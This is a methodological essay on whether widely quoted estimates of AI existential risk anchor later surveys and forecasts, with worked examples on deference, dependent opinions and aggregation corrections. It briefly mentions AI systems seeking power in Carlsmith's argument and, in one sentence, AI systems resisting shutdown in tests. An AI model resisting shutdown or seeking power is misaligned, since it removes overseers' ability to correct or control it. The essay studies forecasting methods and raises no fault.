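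Accuracy on short-run questions also didn't help show whose long-run estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the others.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

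## Whether published AI risk figures pull later estimates

The tournament's participants barely changed each other's estimates, but they had seen earlier estimates of AI risk in the background materials before giving their first answers. Some of those figures had been circulating for years. If the figures influenced participants' estimates, they did so before the debate began, so the lack of movement afterwards isn't evidence against that influence.

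### The figures people repeat

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, the median answer was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The survey also gave a 5% chance that such an AI would kill at least a billion people, according to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with its organisers. Taken literally, the two figures imply that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would always kill everyone. Medians of separate questions need not be consistent, but it is more likely that many respondents used 5% for anything that seemed improbable but still worth worrying about.

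Twelve years later, Michael Aird compiled a database of every existential risk estimate Aird could find. Aird was willing to bet that most readers of the accompanying essay had already seen a figure from the Oxford survey, and believed that such a figure had played a part in Aird's own career change. Aird worried that people anchored on the few estimates they knew and got caught in information cascades, and expected the same to happen with the next prominent set of numbers.

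Those numbers came from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book on existential risk put the chance that unaligned AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century at 1 in 10. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the 1 in 10 could mean anything from about 3% to 30%. Ord also worked at the Oxford institute behind the 2008 survey, so the two figures come from connected groups. Aird admitted to moving significantly toward Ord's estimates just from knowing that Ord held them, reasoning that Ord was very intelligent and had thought about the subject for much longer. A published figure therefore pulled at least one person's estimate, but through learning rather than anchoring, because Aird moved deliberately and for a reason.

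In 2021, Joe Carlsmith reached a similar number by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith then gave a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use, and a 65% chance that some of the systems in use would seek power and do enormous damage. These four probabilities multiply to 13.5%, and the remaining steps, from enormous damage to existential catastrophe, lowered the result to 5%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives Carlsmith's final estimate as above 10%, but Hadshar's comparison still uses the 5%.

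The figure reached its widest audience through AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveys people who publish at AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task. In the same survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. These results are compatible because so many people chose either 5% or 10%. If one respondent in forty had switched from 5% to 10%, the median would have doubled.

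*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the next survey, which had 2,778 respondents. About half of them answered a question on extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Headlines in January 2024 reported this as researchers thinking there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Those headlines left out that half of those who answered gave 5% or more, and that the mean was three times as high.

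The same article quotes researchers who doubted the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to take the existential-risk perspective for granted. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, and suspected that people keen to be heard would be overrepresented. Only about one in seven of those invited replied. If people who follow the debate on AI risk were more likely to reply, respondents had also seen more of the earlier figures than the average AI researcher.

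| Source | Outcome | Time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction caused by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential by unaligned AI | About 2120 | 1 in 10 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines outperform people at everything | None | 5% |
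| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people dying within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |

Four of these sources gave 5% in answer to four different questions. People may have copied the number, but they may also have rounded different estimates to the same familiar figure.

The LEAP experts' median chance of a catastrophe ranged from 0.08% by 2030 with slow AI progress to 10% by 2100 with rapid progress, so they took the date and scenario into account rather than simply repeating a figure they remembered. With rapid progress, they also attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Published figures could still have influenced them. An expert who remembered 10% as the usual figure for the century could have started from it and lowered it for shorter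 periods and slower progress, which would produce much the same medians.

### Seven forecasts in the tournament's materials

The most direct lead comes from a reader of the tournament's report who looked up what participants had been given to read about AI risk. According to this reader, the materials listed seven earlier forecasts: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, not far from the 5% that appeared four times. The reader concluded that the experts had been subconsciously afraid to stray too far from 5%, and that the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, were better at resisting its influence.

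One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, similarly suspected that many others had taken Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate, both in the question's documentation, as the pessimists' position and "didn't want to go above it and be even crazier". If so, they treated the published figures as the upper limit of respectable opinion and held back for fear of standing out, not because of anchoring.

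Hadshar's summary sets the tournament's results beside Ord's 10%, Carlsmith's 5% and the Oxford survey's 5%, which would account for three of the seven entries on the reader's list. It also gives an estimate of 0.0005% by a forecaster named Fodor, where the list has 0.05%. If these are the same estimate, somebody probably copied a probability of 0.0005 as 0.0005%, which made the risk a hundred times smaller.

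The individual forecasts, which are public, don't pile up at or just below 10%, as one would expect if participants had been unwilling to go higher. Two of the 29 AI experts gave far lower figures than everyone else. The others ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty, spread roughly evenly on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. The midpoint of that range on the same scale is 3.2%, so a median of 3% is what one would expect from such wide disagreement. A small cluster would be easy to miss among 29 answers, but there was clearly no ceiling that most participants respected.

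The four estimates of 5% are less striking than they look, because people who estimate small risks mostly choose from a few round numbers. If seven forecasters each independently picked 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, with each number equally likely, at least four of them would pick the same number about one time in six.

The experts and the earlier forecasters also came from overlapping circles. AI risk is a central concern of the effective altruism movement. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The reader who found the list pointed out that most of its estimates came from the same movement, so the experts might have given similar answers without seeing it. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters are also a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing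 forecasts with each other. Their low estimates may therefore be no more independent than the experts' high ones.

A published estimate can also influence later ones through its method. Another participant recalled that roughly one in eight members of their group had borrowed Carlsmith's chain of steps and filled in their own probabilities. The same participant suspected that such chains tend to produce answers around 5%, because people who can't picture a step clearly give it a probability near one half. Six steps at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, at 60% to 4.7%, and at 70% to 11.8%. Forecasters who use the chain could therefore end up near Carlsmith's result without having seen it, and they would all miss any routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

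Question wording explains some of the remaining agreement and disagreement. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The median was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, compared with 2% and 0.225% for the same people without that assumption. The AI Impacts survey of 2022 also asked respondents to assume very capable AI, so its 5% is more comparable to the experts' 6% than to their 3%. Both groups evidently had views about when such AI would arrive and adjusted their answers accordingly, which people merely repeating a list would not have done.

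It is tempting to infer from the superforecasters' low median that the list had no hold on them. The inference depends on how people combine small probabilities. Suppose everyone gave the repeated 5% a weight of 37%, as people typically do with a neutral adviser. Working backwards from the reported medians gives what each group would have said without the list:

| | Reported median | Without the list, if people averaged log-odds | Without the list, if people averaged probabilities |
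|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.08% | Impossible |

If people averaged their own probability with the 5%, a superforecaster at the median of 0.38% gave the 5% a weight of at most about 8%, because a higher weight would have put even someone who started at zero above 0.38%. If they averaged log-odds instead, the list could have multiplied the superforecasters' median by almost five and the experts' by only 1.4. In that case the superforecasters, who look more resistant, would have moved much further than the experts.

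The tournament's results would look much the same whether or not the list had an effect. Every participant could read the materials before making a first forecast, so there are no earlier answers for comparison. The organisers could have tested for an effect by withholding the list from a randomly chosen half of the participants.

### What happened when Americans read about the experts' 5%

AI Impacts came closer to such a comparison in 2024, though with members of the public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of Americans, the largest with 500 people. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each person then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. One text was a control, which argued only that AI might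 contribute a lot to music production.

The median answer was 11% and the mean was 24%. In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer after reading, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. Excluding people who read the control, the mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. Readers saw the claim that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. This was meant to sound alarming, but most readers had already given a higher number. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that people had moved toward the 5%, which for most of them meant lowering their estimates.

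This explanation is attractive because it predicts something surprising, that people above 5% would lower their estimates after reading an argument for concern about AI. Someone who only wanted to please the pollsters would have raised theirs. The explanation also predicts that people below 5% would raise their estimates, so it could be tested by checking whether people on both sides moved toward 5%. The data are public, but each text had few readers. Dividing 500 people among eleven texts gives about 45 readers per text, and if 65% of them kept their answer, only about 16 changed it. Two or three people who misread the question could change the ranking.

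The pull was also probably weaker than in laboratory studies of advice. If readers had given the published figure a weight of 37%, those who started at the poll's average of 24% would have dropped 7 points, to 17%. Readers may instead have found an appeal to experts unpersuasive, or been reassured that experts were less worried than themselves. Reassured readers would have learned something from the figure, and the poll can't separate that from anchoring.

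AI Impacts does not treat the poll as careful research, and some of the answers justify that caution. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. The control text was rated the third most compelling. In the first of the four rounds, which presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Estimates rose overall in later rounds without the counterarguments, so respondents were reacting to some of what they read.

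The answer format affected people's estimates more than most of the arguments did. People answered in a text box, on a slider or with buttons that showed ranges, and those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggested that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The buttons showed no expert's estimate, so a survey can apparently lower answers just by showing that its designers consider small numbers normal. Part of the difference between two published medians may therefore come from the answer format.

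### Respondents who knew the surveyor's opinion

Something similar may have happened among specialists. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The 44 who replied gave a median chance of 20% that a lack of technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and 30% that AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended would do so.

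Bensinger cautioned that some respondents had probably followed the online discussion that led to the survey and might have been anchored by it. They might also have known that Bensinger thought the risk was high, and answered accordingly. In that discussion, Bensinger had quoted a prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five named organisations would give more than 10% to roughly the first outcome. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that category (58%) did so, so any influence the prediction had was not enough to bring the share up to 80%.

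The published figures don't seem to have lowered the respondents' estimates either. Aird compared the results with the database and found them higher than Ord's, Carlsmith's and all but three of the other earlier estimates, of which there were about 15 in total. If respondents had mainly followed the published figures, their median should have been somewhere in the middle of them. The comparison is loose, because a drastically worse future includes outcomes other than extinction.

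Another survey of AI risk researchers, at about the same time, had 75 respondents, and their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Its definition included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made the answers higher than those in Bensinger's survey. But it asked people to choose from a list of 33 probabilities, of which fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger thought this made low answers look more natural. Young later thought much the same about the buttons.

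The two surveys also reached different people. MIRI staff made up 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer and 2% of the other survey's, and they gave much higher probabilities than anyone else. Their answers don't explain the whole difference, since Bensinger's median for the risk from AI systems not doing what was intended was still 26% after excluding them and people who named no employer. It is unclear how much of the rest came from the list of options, the choice of organisations or what respondents knew about Bensinger.

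One researcher described feeling pressure to conform when giving estimates. In an anonymous survey in 2020, the researcher felt odd about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, but did so anyway. On two other occasions, in conversation with people who might find high numbers off-putting, the same researcher gave uncharacteristically low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and noticed only afterwards. Anonymity apparently helped the researcher resist the pressure. This recollection shows that the same person can unintentionally report different numbers to different audiences, but not how common the experience is.

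### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A before-and-after study asks the same people twice, which avoids one weakness of comparing surveys. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. The talk lasted 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

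Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, on the assumption that nobody outside the companies interfered with AI development. People chose from seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one range, from the one centred on 50% to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

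| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern fits the idea that influence is strongest on people new to the subject. Those who already knew the arguments had less to learn from them, and anchoring also tends to be weaker in people who think they know a topic well. The experts' decline is based on two people and could easily be chance.

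Kestin and Soares interpret the shifts as genuine changes in belief, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. That is weak evidence, because the Zurich students also became more confident after seeing others' answers, yet their groups hardly became more accurate. The study had no comparison group that heard a talk on something else. Attendees had chosen to come and knew what the speaker wanted them to believe, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the answers. The survey was anonymous, which should have limited any wish to please the speaker.

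Even with a comparison group, the study could not have separated the effect of hearing a number from the effect of hearing an hour of argument. Surveys of experts have the same problem. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Experts who know AI safety better may be more worried because its arguments are good, because they keep seeing high estimates, or because worried people are more likely to read about it. At Harvard, people who knew more about the subject did not give higher estimates before the talk, but few people unconcerned about AI would attend a talk on a book that predicts human extinction.

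### An experiment with experts

None of these studies showed a published p(doom) to a randomly chosen group of experts and withheld it from another. Everyone in the tournament received the same list, the AI Impacts polls surveyed the public, and the Harvard study had no comparison group. They therefore don't show whether seeing a figure such as 5% changes the estimates experts give, or by how much.

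An experiment could answer this with a single survey. AI researchers would estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, after random assignment to one of five groups:

| Number shown first | Where participants learn it came from |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| 1% | An AI expert in the 2022 tournament |
| 30% | An AI expert in the 2022 tournament |
| 1% | A random draw |
| 30% | A random draw |

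The tournament's experts disagreed so widely that the organisers could probably find real answers close to 1% and 30%. Each participant shown a number would first say whether their own estimate is higher or lower. Few people do that when they read a headline, so the experiment would probably overstate the effect of casual reading.

The main outcome would be an anchoring index, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the difference between the numbers they saw, both measured in log-odds. Suppose the average answer is 3% among participants who saw an expert's estimate of 1%, and 8% among those who saw an expert's estimate of 30%. The answers differ by 1.03 units and the estimates by 3.75, so the index is 0.28. If the averages are 4% and 5% when the same numbers are presented as random draws, the index is 0.06. Anchoring would then explain about a fifth of the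 effect of an expert's number, and the rest would come from participants treating it as information. Comparison with the group that saw no number would show whether the low number, the high number or both had changed people's answers.

About 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in all, should be enough. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 units, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an index of 0.13 and the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 between the two indexes. That standard deviation is somewhat larger than the answers of most of the tournament's AI experts suggest. AI Impacts got 2,778 researchers to answer its 2023 survey, so recruiting 2,000 people should be feasible. A few participants will answer exactly 0%, which has no log-odds, so the experimenters should decide in advance how to count those answers.

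The result would be more useful if the experimenters also asked participants how they would divide a research budget between AI safety and other work, because the doctors in the blood-clot experiment changed their stated probabilities but not their treatments. They could also ask for the same probability a month later, without showing any number. If the groups still differed, the published figure would have changed what people believe, or at least what they remember believing. Otherwise, it would have affected only their original answers.

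To detect fear of standing out, the researchers would also need to vary whether participants expect to be identified. They could tell a random half of each group that their answers would appear under their names, and the other half that nobody would see who gave which answer. If answers moved closer to the expert's number only when names were attached, that would suggest that participants were concerned about their reputations. Comparing the two halves within each group would require a larger sample.

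Most AI researchers have already seen several p(doom) figures, and an experiment cannot undo that exposure. Even if seeing another figure did not change their estimates, the first one they saw might have changed them a lot. The experimenters should therefore ask participants at the end which estimates they remember, and repeat the experiment with students just starting in machine learning, many of whom will not yet have a number in mind.

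## Reporting and collecting estimates without losing independence

Surveys can't undo people's earlier exposure to p(doom) figures, but respondents can say how much of their estimate is their own, and organisers can avoid influencing them further.

### Own impressions and overall views

In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) distinguishes a person's own impression, which is based only on the arguments, from their overall view, which also takes other people's opinions into account. A researcher who hears a colleague's new argument for a low p(doom) may change their own impression, but one who hears only that the colleague's estimate is 2% should change their overall view and not their impression.

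Aird recommends that people base decisions on their overall views but be willing to state their own impressions, and always say which of the two they are giving. For example, Aird's own impression was that a permanent dystopia might be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed, so Aird gave the idea less weight when choosing what to work on, but kept mentioning it so that the community's beliefs would not become too uniform.

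Aaron Gertler's *EA Concepts* (2018) uses two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max, to show what goes wrong when people share only overall views. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and tells Max, who had privately thought 80% and now moves to 70%. When Aaron asks for Max's view, Max says 70%, and Aaron moves to 65%. If Max had said 80%, both would have ended at 70%. Aaron moved too little because Max's 70% was already an average of Max's estimate and Aaron's own.

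An outsider who averages Aaron's 60% and Max's 70% also gets 65%, and has unknowingly given Aaron three quarters of the weight.

Geoffrey Hinton has given estimates both with and without adjusting for other people's opinions. In a question-and-answer session that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, posted in June 2024, he put the existential threat from AI at more than 50%. He added that other people think it is lower, and that a figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10% to 20%.

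The two halves of this remark are now quoted separately. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the higher figure. Axios lists the 10% to 20% beside estimates from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, without mentioning that Hinton's range allows for other people's views. Hinton doesn't always mention this either. TechSpot quotes him agreeing with Musk on a 10% to 20% chance that AI will take over. A reader could easily assume that the two reached the same number independently.

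The people Hinton knows presumably include Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him and puts the risk near zero. A list that includes both men's estimates would then count LeCun's opinion once directly and again, in part, through Hinton's estimate.

Suppose a scientist's own impression is 50% and ten colleagues' impressions are all 5%. The eleven impressions average 9.1%. If the scientist instead publishes an overall view of 15% while the colleagues publish their impressions, the average falls to 5.9%. If all eleven had moved the same fraction of the way toward the group's mean, the average would have stayed at 9.1%. The average shifts because some people defer more than others, and readers can't see who deferred.

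Hinton also adjusts his estimate surprisingly far toward other people's views. If he averaged probabilities, he would have to give those views at least 70% of the weight to go from 50% to 15%, even if everyone else put the risk at zero. If he averaged log-odds, he could get there by weighting his own view equally with a consensus of 3%. He may not have followed any rule.

Mistakes about what others believe can also affect an overall view. Earlier in the same video, Hinton put Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence in catastrophe at 99.999%. If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky's book, rejects that figure as much too high.

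### How separate the two can be

The distinction is older than the public debate about p(doom). *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces it to a 2008 blog comment. A year later, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out the difficulty that people depend on others to varying degrees. If one person has just looked something up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago, it is unclear whether either has an impression of their own.

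AI researchers also take much of their evidence on trust. Someone who believes that AI systems sometimes resist being shut down has usually read about the tests rather than run them. So even when two researchers set aside other people's final probabilities and report their own impressions, both impressions can contain the same error.

A commenter on Aird's essay thought it hard to keep the two kinds of belief apart for long. They suggested a division of labour in which people whose main contribution is their opinions concentrate on direct evidence and partly ignore what others think. This would make their views a worse guide for their own decisions but more useful to everyone else. Another commenter wanted people to act on their own impressions too, because a community whose members all act on similar overall views may put too much effort into the scenario most of them expect. Aird replied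 that a community can spread its efforts deliberately, and that people differ in what they are good at.

Few people seem to do any of this. A commenter on Gertler's post remarked that hardly anyone follows the principle, even though almost everyone agrees with it.

### When a second believer adds evidence

Someone who finds only overall views has to judge how much evidence each additional person's view adds. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs, however many followers there are.

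Goldman's proof uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a leader says that a claim is true and a follower agrees. The follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

**P(follower agrees, if the leader is right) / P(follower agrees, if the leader is wrong)**

A blind follower agrees whether the leader is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of someone who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The follower's agreement adds evidence only if they are less likely to agree when the leader is wrong. This can happen because the follower investigated separately, or listened to the leader's reasons and looked for flaws the leader had missed.

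A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Goldman would not side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice with no information about whether experts formed their views independently may assume they did. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person.

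Most real cases fall between copying and independence. Suppose a leader and a follower are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the follower copies the leader 80% of the time and otherwise judges independently. If the leader says yes, the odds that yes is correct are multiplied by 0.75/0.25 = 3. The follower then also says yes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95 if yes is correct, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 if it is wrong. The follower's yes therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, compared with 3 for an independent yes.

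| How often the follower copies | Effect of the follower's yes on the odds | Chance that yes is right, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Never | × 3 | 90% |
| 50% of the time | × 1.4 | 81% |
| 80% of the time | × 1.12 | 77% |
| Always | × 1 | 75% |

About ten followers who copy 80% of the time must all say yes to add as much evidence as one independent expert. But a single no from a follower counts as much as an independent expert's, because followers only disagree when they judge independently. That no divides the odds by 3 and brings the chance back to 50%, so in a community where people mostly repeat each other, a dissenter deserves far more attention than another supporter.

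Readers usually don't know how often people copy, so a unanimous group can be less convincing than a single supporter. Suppose it is equally likely that all the followers copy the leader or that they all judge independently, each with a 75% chance of being right. If the leader says yes, one follower's yes multiplies the odds that yes is correct by 1.4. Ten followers who all say yes multiply those odds by only 1.06, because ten independent people would rarely be unanimous, which makes copying by far the likelier explanation.

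### Coady's and Lackey's replies

Alexandra (2014), reviewing a book by the philosopher David Coady, illustrates Goldman's view with an example. Bob believes something because Andrew, an expert, told him. Bob then tells Charles, who has already heard it from Andrew. On Goldman's view, Bob's report gives Charles no further reason to believe it.

Coady thinks Charles may have gained one. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt describe Coady's example of a weather forecaster whom many sensible people trust because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging who does it well, so their trust is evidence about the forecaster.

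Goldman's formula can allow for this. Suppose a novice gives an even chance that the leader is an expert who is right 75% of the time and an even chance that the leader is only guessing. If the leader says yes, the claim is 62.5% likely. A follower who can tell experts from guessers 80% of the time then checks the leader's record and agrees only if the leader seems to be an expert. This follower agrees 56% of the time when the leader is right and 40% of the time when the leader is wrong, because leaders who are right are more often experts. The agreement multiplies the odds by 1.4, which makes the claim 70% likely. Coady is therefore right that a follower who never examines the claim can add evidence, but this follower is not a non-discriminating reflector as Goldman defines the term.

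Followers' approval can at most establish that the leader is a real expert, so no number of followers can make the claim more than 75% likely. People who follow a famous scientist on extinction also have no record of extinction forecasts to check. They can check the scientist's work on neural networks, but they are all checking the same achievements.

Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady and rejected the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, sets out her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad thinks about Beth's answer or her reliability before copying, his agreement adds some evidence. If he copies without thinking, he is being irrational, and that alone is reason to ignore his answer. Lackey concludes that neither case requires a special rule about dependence.

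Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how the chickens move their heads, and millions of other people tell it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree and so their answers count as one judgment.

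For Barnett, then, whether agreement counts as evidence depends on whether one could have predicted it. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answers but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. Nobody can be sure beforehand that they will agree, and when they do, the odds that they are right rise from 5:1 to 10:1. If Chad is known never to change a copied answer, their agreement adds no evidence, however carefully Chad checks her answers.

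This account fits published p(doom) figures better than copying does. Forecasters who fill in the same chain of steps, as some in the tournament did with Carlsmith's, are like the people who watch the chickens strut, even if they never see each other's results. Careful readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book are like Chad checking Beth's work. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they would usually have found a mistake when there was one, and later readers add less if they tend to miss the same mistakes.

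Barnett also points out that agreement between two people can be stronger evidence than it would be if their judgments were independent. People who have complementary strengths, or who look for chances to disagree, seldom make the same mistake, so an answer they share is especially likely to be right. A number that a known sceptic and a known pessimist both accept is better evidence than the same number from two allies.

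### Asking before showing

The simplest protection is to record people's estimates before they see anyone else's. An organiser can average these first answers and still let people discuss and revise them afterwards. A public website can work this way too. Estimize hid other people's forecasts from each user until that user had made one.

This has a drawback for participants. Yaniv (2012) argues that people who already hold an opinion give others' advice too little weight and so gain less from it than they could. Suppose five people make equally good, independent estimates, each with an error variance of 1. The average of all five has a variance of 0.2, but someone who has committed to an estimate and gives only 37% of the weight to the average of the other four ends up with a variance of 0.43. The organiser can still achieve 0.2 by averaging the first answers, so the group's estimate should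 come from those. Participants who need a number for their own decisions should see that average and be told how it was calculated.

Hiding the crowd's forecast also means that people who know little have to answer without help. That may be acceptable on a forecasting site, where better-informed users outnumber them or their mistakes cancel out. It is worse for someone who has to make a decision the same day. For p(doom), a site can hide only its own figures, while the best-known ones remain in the news.

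Organisers could therefore also ask respondents which figures they have seen and whose opinions influenced them. They should ask this after collecting the estimate, since asking first would remind people of the numbers. This information matters because, as the table of copying rates shows, the same two yes answers can justify anything from 75% to 90% confidence, depending on the copying rate. Their recollections would be rough, however, because people forget where they saw a number, and someone who anchored on a headline may sincerely report that it had no effect.

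Surveys can ask for both people's own impressions and their overall views with little extra effort. The average of own impressions would better summarise the group's evidence, while the overall views would show what its members are likely to act on. A large gap between a person's two answers would also show how much they defer to others. Giving both numbers is riskier for public figures, as Hinton's case shows, because other people can quote whichever one suits them. Putting both in the same sentence only partly protects against this, and a scientist who expects to see "more than 50%" in a headline may prefer to give only the overall view.

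### Correcting an average for shared information

An analyst may be able to correct the average even if respondents have influenced each other or read the same things. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for their own estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's, then combine the two using a method they call "pivoting".

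As a simplified example, suppose everyone has read a published p(doom) of 10% and gives it half the weight in their own estimate. The other half goes to their own impressions, which average 4%, so their stated estimates average 7%. When they guess what others will say, they know the others have also read the 10%, but they don't know the others' impressions, and their best substitute for those is their own estimate. Their guesses therefore average halfway between 10% and 7%, or 8.5%.

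The guesses are closer to the published figure than the estimates are, and this reveals the direction in which the published figure has pulled everyone. The simplest version of the method, the minimal pivot, moves the average the same distance the other way:

**corrected average = average estimate + (average estimate − average guess about others)**

In this example, the minimal pivot gives 7 + (7 − 8.5) = 5.5%, which is closer than the 7% average to the 4% that people reached by themselves. Moving the average twice as far would recover the 4% exactly, but an analyst would have to know that people gave the published figure half the weight. The minimal pivot is cautious because it moves the average by the smallest amount that any such weight could justify.

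In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley tested the method in three experiments, one with controlled information and two with real-world forecasts. He found that the minimal pivot can significantly outperform the plain average. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes a stronger correction.

In an experiment where people estimated a coin's bias, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true value was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. With low p(doom) figures, it can even give impossible answers. If people's estimates average 5% and their guesses of others' estimates average 12%, the corrected average is −2%. Applying the same correction to log-odds gives 2%, which is a possible value but not necessarily an accurate one.

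The method also depends on people predicting each other's forecasts reasonably well. In the tournament, strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, and a similar error would push the corrected average too low. Respondents may also have little private information about extinction. If nearly everything they know comes from the same public arguments, the correction has little to recover and may mostly amplify noise. Pivoting seems more promising for near-term questions about AI, where people in different companies have seen different things and the outcomes will show whether the correction helped.

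### Many published figures or none

Aird worried that people anchored on the few risk estimates they knew, and responded by publishing a database of as many estimates as possible. Aird hoped that varied estimates would give people many different anchors, whose effects would partly cancel, and that readers would notice how much the estimates differed.

Whether the anchors in a list cancel depends on where they lie relative to the reader's own impression. Suppose a reader whose impression is 1% sees estimates of 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, which average 29%. If the reader gives that average a weight of 37%, they end up at 11.4%, compared with 4.3% if they had seen only the 10% estimate. If they average log-odds instead, the results are much closer, at 2.7% after the list and 2.4% after the single estimate, but the anchors in the list still don't cancel. A list keeps a reader's result from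 depending on which single estimate they happen to see, but it doesn't remove any bias in who publishes estimates. Aird acknowledged that people who estimate existential risks tend to be especially concerned about them, so the bias is probably upward.

A list of estimates can also lead to double counting. The slides *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates* warn about this, and about giving poor sources equal weight or combining estimates of different things. The slides propose sorting estimates into categories, possibly weighting them, and showing several kinds of average along with the spread.

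Publishing nothing would avoid these problems, and *If Anyone Builds It* gives another reason to dislike single figures. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Readers who mistake the second opinion for the first may give up on prevention. Giving a separate probability for each way society might respond would avoid this confusion and make it easier to see which parts of two people's estimates agree.

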